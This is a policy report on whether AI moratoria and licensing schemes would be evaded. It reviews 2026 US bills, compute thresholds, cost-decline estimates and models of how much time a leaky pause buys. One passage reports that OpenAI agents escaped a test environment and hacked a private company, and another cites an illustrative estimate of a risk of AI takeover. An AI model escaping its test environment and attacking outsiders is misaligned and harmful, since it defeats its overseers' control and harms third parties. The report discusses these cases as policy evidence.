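# Would bad actors evade AI moratoria and licensing? The evasion argument and the case for targeted governance

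## Pauses, licences and targeted rules: what is being proposed

Since 2023, scientists, legislators and some heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed that governments halt the development of the most powerful AI systems or require a licence for it. Their reasons include lost jobs, AI-designed weapons and a loss of human control over the systems. Opponents object that, as with other bans, the law-abiding will stop and everyone else will carry on in secret, abroad, or just below the legal threshold. Some of these opponents want no new rules, while others want narrower ones aimed at particular severe dangers and at the few companies whose systems could cause them.

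Most of the proposals described here are American because most of the companies they concern are American. The proposals differ in which aspects of AI development they would regulate.

### What a developer may do without asking

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) as they go. *Compute* is the computing power this takes. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would take about a month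 to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like these thresholds because a company can estimate its compute before training starts. But compute is a crude measure of danger, so a threshold can cover a harmless model that took a lot of training and miss a dangerous one that took less.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

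The rules in this debate differ in what a developer may ordinarily do without asking anyone. Suppose a company has 20,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre and wants to start training a model on Monday. The training will take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about ten weeks on those chips.

A *moratorium*, or pause, halts a defined activity for a set or open-ended time. If it covers training above some size, a company can't do that training, and no official has the power to give it permission. The company may still sell its existing models and run small experiments, unless the halt covers those too.

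*Licensing* makes an activity illegal for anyone without permission from an authority, which can refuse or withdraw that permission. A company that has submitted its plans is no better off while it waits than it would be under a moratorium, but it can try to persuade the authority to approve them. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio licences, wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that the first reality of a licence is "an act of exclusion".

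Under *targeted governance*, a company can start a training run without general permission to develop AI. The rules address specified severe risks, the few developers able to cause them, or the points where harm happens. They may still impose duties on the company. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a draft bill of June 2026 that would require the largest developers to publish a safety plan. An official may even have the power to stop a run in an emergency, but the run continues unless the government acts.

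In practice these categories overlap. Licensing is little more than a filing duty if officials approve everyone within a week, and it amounts to a moratorium if they never approve anyone. A pause can also lead to licensing, as it would under both pause bills now before Congress.

### The letter and the agency

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No such pause followed. The findings of the U.S. Senate's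 *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote the core of the letter, including the often forgotten condition that the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". So the signatories were aware from the start that some developers might not take part. *Verification* now refers to the ways an outside party can check that others are keeping a rule or treaty.

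In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, instead urged the US Senate to create a regulator that would license AI development above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw those licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made much the same proposal soon afterwards. Altman's threshold was based on capability, which is hard to establish before a model exists. Later proposals have based theirs on compute, electric power or a company's value. The Brookings article accepted Altman's agency and safety standards but rejected the licence because it would enrich the companies that held one, while free open models would leave a large gap in any protection it gave.

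### The pauses and licences on the table

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the data-centre bill on 25 March 2026. From the day it became law, it would ban building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States, including work already under way. The ban covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks wired for 20 kilowatts or more, whether or not anyone trains AI there.

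The imagined company could still start its training run on Monday because its chips are already in place, but it could not add another 20,000. The halt has no end date. Before it could be lifted, Congress would have to pass laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release, workers share in the gains from AI, and new data centres neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment. Local communities would also need the power to refuse a data centre, and one of the laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium.

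The bill's sponsors considered evasion. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. To be exempt, a country would have to meet a long list of requirements. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban would not affect chips that are already overseas or those that other countries make themselves. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

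Sanders went further in September, this time with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban, a pause and a licence. The ban would apply to building superintelligence, which their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover far less capable systems, starting with those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would revise every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set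 of data) until the department had its full staff and had issued its safety rules. Nobody could deploy an unreleased one during that time either.

The imagined company's run, at five times the threshold, would be prohibited during the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that once the pause ended, the company would have to submit its plans before development and win approval before public deployment. It is unclear when the pause would end, because that depends on how fast an administration staffs a department it may not want. People who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to exist. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though the domestic pause would not depend on them.

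Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposes licensing AI companies first and then their high-risk models. She released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 as a framework and has not yet introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the terms. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. A company could lose its charter for the worst conduct, a penalty that Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens to a corporate death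 sentence.

Once chartered, the imagined company could start immediately and would have to ask again only before releasing a high-risk model. It might first have to sell its data centre, because Jayapal would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon would have to choose. The framework does not define "AI company", which is a serious gap because it has no compute threshold either. Three people who adapt an open-weight model for dentists would need a federal charter if the term is read broadly, while a car maker that trains a large model for its own use might not need one if it is read narrowly.

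A writer in Common Dreams argued in October 2026 that Congress should require frontier developers to get a federal licence before selling shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was then preparing a public offering at a valuation near $2 trillion, and its draft prospectus reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". To get a licence, a developer would have to accept independent evaluation before deployment, carry insurance in proportion to the harm it could cause, and submit to an authority that could pause training regardless of its supply contracts. The writer is concerned about contracts because Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The writer also argues that once pension funds hold the shares, millions of households will have a stake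 in opposing any slowdown. Companies that are already listed, such as Alphabet and Meta, would need the licence for their frontier work too. A developer that stayed private, or listed abroad, might avoid a rule that takes effect when shares are sold.

### Congress after the November elections

None of these proposals is law. In the elections of November 2026 Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AI had a part in that. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data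 centres, and over 100 local communities had already adopted moratoria by March. (A local halt is about the easiest kind to avoid, since a developer can build in the next county.)

Still, 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the 67 needed to override a veto. President Trump opposes restrictions on the industry, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Instead, an order from the start of June 2026 invites developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

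The Democrats have no agreed plan either. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation. The leading ideas it lists include safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. Most would let a developer start training without permission. A pause still has supporters. Sanders intends to revive the superintelligence bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and a new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

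### Who would not comply

Much of the disagreement over evasion comes from people picturing different "bad actors". In this report, a *non-complying actor* is a criminal group, firm or state that develops or obtains AI in breach of a rule or outside its reach.

A small malicious group is unlikely to assemble ten thousand H100s for a month, or the engineers to run them. It could more easily download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards, steal a model, or misuse a commercial service. A moratorium on training would not remove models that are already published, so the evasion argument is strong for this kind of group and present capabilities. It is weaker for future capabilities, because the group depends on models trained by others, and a moratorium could stop those developers from training new ones.

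A rival firm may have the money and staff for a frontier training run, and a commercial reason to cheat. It could split a run into pieces, report a figure just below the threshold, or move to a country with looser rules. But it also has premises, investors, employees who might talk and executives who fear prison. The penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill would therefore deter it far more than they would deter a gang of extortionists.

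States are the hardest actors to control. A foreign government can pay for large data centres and hide them behind military secrecy, and no licensing office in Washington has authority over it. That leaves export controls, treaties and pressure. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against the data-centre bill, bases its argument largely on the threat from states and calls a pause by one country unilateral disarmament. The kinds of actor can also overlap. The same piece reports that Chinese hackers have already used a program based on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, and hackers may work for themselves, their government or both.

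Policymakers can respond to such actors in two ways. *Nonproliferation* means limiting how many of them have a dangerous capability. *Resilience* means limiting the harm the capability can do once many have it, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Pauses and licences are mainly nonproliferation measures, while targeted governance draws on both approaches.

Proponents of the evasion argument believe that a pause or a licence would restrain careful developers but not dangerous ones, and so would do little good or even cause harm. Defenders of pauses and licences answer that frontier training takes so many chips, and so few organisations can do it, that a rule can limit the worst dangers even if some developers evade it. Advocates of targeted governance would put binding duties on the largest developers, add safeguards at the points where harm happens, and let everyone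 else build without needing permission.

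## The argument that determined actors would ignore a ban or a licence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the evasion argument in 2023, when OpenAI and others were asking for licences. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treats licensing and the proposed six-month pause as versions of one policy, nonproliferation. The argument runs as follows:

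1. A licence rule stops nobody by itself, because malicious actors can ignore it and train their models anyway.
2. Enforcement therefore depends on finding the training. The usual proposal is to make data centres report any customer who uses a lot of computing power.
3. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model of any given capability, so the surveillance has to reach smaller and smaller users, with ever more cooperation between countries.
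4. In the end too many people can afford the training for anyone to police them. The rule will "at most" have bought a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a licence for only the most powerful models is "perhaps" more feasible. They still think it would take extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied willingly.

The evasion argument depends mostly on the falling cost of training a dangerous model. If training one always took a huge data centre, governments could enforce a ban or a licence by monitoring those data centres and leave everyone else alone.

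### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to image classifiers, which took 44 times less compute to train to the same accuracy in 2019 than in 2012. That is an improvement of only about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for language models are much higher, though they vary.

At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, lists three estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. They come from the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of prices for open models.

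Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6-fold. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests, and assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. But k differed considerably between the three families, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

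The highest estimates come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year*, an analysis from December 2025. It measures how quickly others can match an existing capability with less compute, which is closer to an evader's situation. For each capability level, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which is hard to take seriously as a measurement. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6-fold estimate, called the method unreliable for that reason, though he too thought 3-fold was too low for catching up. The author expected 20-fold for the following year, give or take a factor of ten.

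Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the whole literature and estimates 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by a factor r each year, the cost reaches $1 million after ln 100 / ln r years. The same arithmetic applies to the compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the Sanders and Casar bill. A company that needs 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for some capability now will eventually need fewer than the threshold.

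| Yearly fall in cost | Estimate from | Time from $100 million to $1 million | Time from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, low end | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 8 months |
| 16-fold | *Catch-up algorithmic progress*, median | 1.7 years | 7 months |
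| 60-fold | *Catch-up algorithmic progress*, weighted average | 1.1 years | 5 months |

The dollar figures assume that the price of computing power stays constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it falls about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the 4.2 years to 3.4. The same paper also gives an example in chips. If computing requirements fall 3-fold a year, a model that needs 10,000 H100s now will need only about 1,000 in two years, so inspectors must either expand their monitoring over time or monitor broadly from the start. The paper is about how to make AI treaties verifiable, so people who want international limits also accept the premise that costs are falling.

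Narayanan and Kapoor's "few years" therefore holds up well at the low estimates but looks too long at the high ones. A few years may still be worthwhile. Amodei wrote in September 2026, in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it for safety work.

### Why the best models get dearer

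These figures all concern a fixed capability, but the cost of training the world's best model is rising. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and the largest have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

At a 6-fold improvement a year, better methods let an evader with a fixed computing budget do after two years what would once have taken 36 times as much compute. The leading developers benefit from the same methods and also use 25 times as much compute as before, so the evader can match what they could do earlier but falls further behind what they can do now.

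How worrying that is depends on the danger. A model needs a certain level of ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and that help is no less dangerous when better models exist elsewhere. Epoch AI describes the fear that novices could afford to train such models themselves soon after the best models can give that help. Military or commercial advantage depends instead on being ahead of others, and staying ahead gets more expensive every year.

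Evaders gain on law-abiding developers during a moratorium because those developers have stopped training. Under a licence, licensed developers keep training and evaders may stay behind them, but the evaders still eventually reach any given level of danger.

But researchers measured all of these rates while the frontier was advancing, and some of the fall in cost depends on that advance. One cheap way to build a capable model is *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one that someone has already built. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

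Some improvements also help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind current language models, gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs directly and estimates that a decade of progress may amount to only a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. These experiments were tiny, and applying them to modern models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Still, they suggest that a worldwide halt to large training runs would also slow the fall in cost, so the times in the table are probably too short for that case. The table is a better guide to a halt in the United States alone, because developers elsewhere would keep improving their methods.

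### Four ways around a rule

An actor determined to evade a pause or a licensing rule can hide its work, move to another jurisdiction, stay under the rule's threshold, or obtain a model from someone else. Each method defeats a different part of the rule.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the 2023 open letter, argued that the US government could not enforce a moratorium at home because it had neither the staff nor the technical means to check who was training what. It would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, without a reliable list of whom to ask. Unless an insider talked, the commentary said, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". It contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need uranium and centrifuges that are hard to get and have few other uses, whereas data and computing power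 are everywhere. But the commentary does not distinguish ordinary computing power from ten thousand top-end chips running together for a month, which are much less widely available.

Developers can escape a law's reach by moving their work abroad, often legally. A milder rule may already have had this effect in Britain. According to Onward's *Permission to learn*, uncertain copyright law leads AI developers, including British ones, to train their models abroad. Onward is a think tank that argues for a looser copyright rule, but its account is plausible because training can take place anywhere with chips and electricity.

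Opponents of a pause by only some countries expect much the same on a larger scale. Researchers would take jobs with laboratories elsewhere, in many cases working remotely from home. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment in the hope of getting ahead. An illegal laboratory in a pausing country could also keep its staff hidden at home and rent chips abroad. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill is meant to block this route.

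A developer can stay under the threshold without secrecy by building a model that is smaller than the law's definition of a frontier model but uses its size more efficiently. The yearly revision in the Sanders and Casar bill could lower the threshold to cover such models, but each cut would bring in more developers, including some whose work is harmless. A threshold on training also doesn't cover improvements made afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now raise a finished model's performance by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer.

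The last route is to let others do the training. The actor can download a model, steal one, distil a closed one by collecting its answers, or misuse a commercial service. According to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), Anthropic reported on 10 September 2026 that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. Five of the reported cases could have supported biological weapons development. None of these actors needed to train a frontier model, so requiring a licence to train one would not have caught them, though a licence that made developers screen their customers might have caught some.

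### Who keeps working after the careful stop

The strongest claim in the evasion argument is that a rule removes from the field the people who respect rules, who are also likely to be the people who take safety seriously. Opponents of a partial pause predict that illegal laboratories would care less about safety than legal ones, and that the researchers who left for unrestricted countries would be the least cautious in the field. Secrecy would increase the risk, because a hidden laboratory cannot invite outsiders to test its models.

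Suppose ten laboratories are close to a dangerous capability, eight of them careful and two reckless. A ban stops all eight careful ones and one of the reckless. The number of reckless laboratories has halved, but their share of the laboratories still working has risen from a fifth to all of them. A supporter of the ban will point out that only one laboratory could now cause a disaster, down from ten, and an opponent will answer that nobody competent is left to build defences against it.

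So the selection claim needs a further premise, that careful developers protect everyone else. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, supplied it in September 2026. He accepted that autonomous AI agents pose risks and endorsed placing independent observers inside AI companies. But he said the "far bigger risk" was a "malevolent actor" with a better AI than the one protecting Americans (News, *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings*, 2026). If he is right, stopping the eight is a mistake even if the ban also stops one of the other two.

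The evasion argument also depends on whether law-abiding developers are the careful ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked a private company. OpenAI is among the most visible developers, and its chief executive had asked for licensing.

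Voluntary restraint favours the least careful companies more than a law would. A company that slows down alone loses its position to less careful rivals, and Amodei said in his September essay that action by one company would not be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That would leave a company's rivals free to carry on, whereas a binding rule would at least hold back those in the same country.

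### The race with China

The rival that matters most in Washington is China. Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* argued against the 2023 letter that China would probably not agree to a moratorium, and that powerful AI was more likely to be developed safely in American and European laboratories than under an authoritarian government.

By September 2026 President Trump held this position. After Amodei called for a slowdown and several rival executives backed him, Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax, so in his view a slowdown would give up the lead for nothing. Many people who accept the danger still share his worry about China. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing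 down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too, and that restrictions in a single country would be very hard to sustain.

This complaint differs from the one about criminals ignoring a licence, and more inspectors in Texas would not address it. An agreement that binds both the United States and China might, and Amodei did ask for negotiations with "authoritarian powers". Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His objection is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because China will not be bound by a treaty that the United States refuses to discuss. China's government was no more welcoming, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the laboratories' warnings, which included one about the danger of a Chinese lead, as "fearmongering".

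A scholar of international relations, writing in Business Standard, disputes the premise and argues that a slower American industry would slow China's as well. This could happen because, as *Catch-up algorithmic progress* explains, followers can train on data that a leading model generates, and a leader's success shows them what is worth attempting. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models in this way, an American pause would shrink the lead less than Trump fears. It would still shrink the lead somewhat, unless Chinese progress stopped altogether.

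### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that licensing is infeasible to enforce and also that it would concentrate the industry in a few large companies. In *AI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed that these two complaints tend to come together, although it is very hard for both to be true at once. If nobody can enforce the rule, competitors can ignore it, so it doesn't stifle them. He allowed one exception, a rule that hurts other developers but doesn't hurt them enough.

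Opponents of licensing can reply that the rule affects those who obey it differently from those who ignore it. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* argues that a licence holds back domestic competitors who comply, while foreign competitors who ignore it no longer face American competition. A start-up in Ohio with investors and a lawyer will apply for the licence and wait, so the rule stifles it, but the rule cannot be enforced against a military laboratory abroad that never applies.

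Logically, this answers Mowshowitz, but it means accepting that the government can enforce the rule against companies with premises and shareholders, including the American companies that now train the most capable models. The rule would then be unenforceable only against other actors, so the argument is incomplete without evidence that those actors can reach a dangerous capability now or soon. An actor with a hundredth of the necessary budget would have to wait about four years at the lowest of the estimates above and little more than one year at the highest.

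The reply is also weaker against a licence with a high threshold. A start-up that trains small models does not need a licence, so the rule does not stifle it unless fine-tuning someone else's large model also counts, as it does under the Sanders and Casar bill. Lowering the threshold each year as methods improve would bring more start-ups under the rule, while keeping it fixed would let increasingly capable models go unlicensed.

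## The argument that pauses and licences work despite some evasion

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the detailed case for AI licensing and what a licensing agency would do. It appeared in July 2023, two months after Altman asked the Senate for such an agency. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily endorse every claim.

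### What a licence would involve

For the imagined company with 20,000 H100-equivalents, the full version of the scheme would go roughly like this:

1. Government, developers, academics and consumer representatives agree on safety standards, and keep revising them as the technology changes.
2. The company registers with a regulator and reports what it is developing. The regulator can audit it, and the law protects employees who report problems.
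3. Before training starts, the company assesses which dangerous abilities the model might gain and whether anyone could control it.
4. The company applies for permission to train. It has to show, for instance, that it can protect the model from thieves and that it keeps a register of safety incidents.
5. Outside experts examine the trained model, and the company applies for permission to release it. Depending on the results, it may release the model freely, release it with safeguards, or not release it at all.
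6. The company keeps monitoring the model in use and repeats the assessment if new dangers appear. The regulator can withdraw the licence if the company breaks the standards.

Other industries, such as medicine, commonly require permission to release a product. Fewer require permission to develop one, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and that American laboratories must register to handle certain pathogens. They would consider requiring such permission for AI because thieves can steal a model before release and developers use new models internally long before the public does. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds a possible licence for the data centre. Microsoft would then need a licence to host the training, and OpenAI would need licences to train the model and to release it.

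The 2023 proposal reserved licences for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate. It described licensing the models of the time as possibly excessive, and its own definition of a frontier model as too imprecise for a statute.

That matters in American law because an agency can refuse permission only where Congress has given it the power to do so, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Some courts have also treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, so a developer could argue that requiring a licence to publish a model's parameters is censorship in advance. The argument looks weaker against a licence to run a data centre. Smith considers placing the licensing body in the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency, and thinks speed may be the body's most important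 quality.

### What an evader gives up

None of these steps would catch a developer that never applies for a licence. Defenders of licensing reply that very few organisations could train a frontier model, and that governments already know who they are. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes three frontier companies in its worked example.

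A known company that goes underground also loses much of what made it dangerous. Many of its researchers will leave rather than risk prison, and those who stay can't publish or easily change jobs. Investors have no legal way to profit from an illegal model. The company can no longer openly place large chip orders, and it has to hide from the customers whose payments would have funded its next training run. A state-backed laboratory abroad keeps its staff and funding, so the American law alone hinders it much less.

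Most of the known companies may not want to evade the rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. A law that binds them all removes the reason to continue. This also weakens the claim that a rule removes only careful developers from the field, since some developers are reckless mainly because their competitors are.

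### How much time a leaky pause buys

Suppose the leading developers stop and the nearest evader is L months behind, meaning its best model matches what the leaders had L months ago. Suppose also that it has progressed as fast as they have until now. If it continues at a fraction f of that speed, it reaches the level where the leaders stopped after L/f months. With L = 4, this takes 4 months at f = 1, 8 months at f = 0.5 and 16 months at f = 0.25.

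If the leaders stopped in time, the evader still has some way to go before its model is dangerous. Say the dangerous capability lies D months beyond the halted frontier at the old speed. Without a pause, the leaders would get there in D months. With one, the evader gets there after (L + D)/f months, so the pause delays the danger by (L + D)/f − D months. For a lead of 4 months and a danger 12 months away:

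| Evader's speed (f) | Months to reach the halted frontier | Months to reach the danger | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 64 | 52 |

If a pause doesn't slow an evader, it gains only as much time as the leaders' head start. Halving the evader's speed gains five times as much time. Defenders of pauses can therefore accept that someone will keep developing AI during a pause, as long as they do so slowly.

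*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted. Those figures imply an f of between one third and two thirds for China.

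The difference comes from how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they distil American models, copy proven methods and buy training data months later at a fraction of the original price. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which reasons that American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute and should therefore lead by 13 months. Distillation would then close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence for the distillation figure is scarce.

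But if the halted companies keep selling access to their best models, an evader could copy them and might approach the frontier at nearly full speed, slowing down only once it had caught up. With f = 1 up to the frontier and f = 0.25 beyond it, the evader in the table would catch up in 4 months and reach the danger point after 52 months. The early warning would be much shorter, but most of the delay would remain.

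Export controls on chips, sanctions on investors and better protection of trade secrets lower f. A pause could raise it, even above 1, if researchers and investment moved abroad, as opponents of a partial pause predict. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to the piece, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't end it. If that is right, policies meant to lower f may be less useful than persuading Beijing that the danger is real.

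The L/f model also does not account for theft. An evader that steals the leaders' best model reaches the halted frontier the same day, however slow its own development is. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out the intelligence service of a major state, and that racing ahead could therefore give China each new capability soon after it is developed. A slowdown used to improve security might even increase the United States' lead. Licensing has an advantage here because a regulator can make protection against theft a condition of training.

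The leaders also do not have to stop completely. If they slow to a fraction s of their former speed, the evader catches up after L/(f − s) months, or never if f is no greater than s. With L = 4, f = 0.5 and s = 0.25, catching up takes 16 months, twice as long as after a full stop. A partial slowdown may also shorten the lead less than one would expect, because capability depends on how many times compute has doubled. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in compute, or four doublings, is equivalent to a 13-month lead, so giving up half of their compute would set American laboratories back about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would make the loss about four to seven months.

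A temporary delay can still be worth having if people use it well. Amodei wants an "extra year or two" because today's models can teach researchers a lot about how to build AI safely and what can go wrong, and researchers have barely had time to study them. In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, going at full speed from AI that can do all coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that kept the United States ahead of China would reduce that risk to about 40%. These numbers are guesses offered as an example, and a 40% risk is still appalling, but someone who believes anything close to them would prefer a one-year delay to none.

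### Pausing alone, slowing together or signing a treaty

Matuschak's *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an essay in which Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, made an early case for slowing down. Grace argued that people concerned about AI had dismissed slowing it as impossible or useless without serious thought. The advocates of 2026 have given the idea more thought, and they want quite different things.

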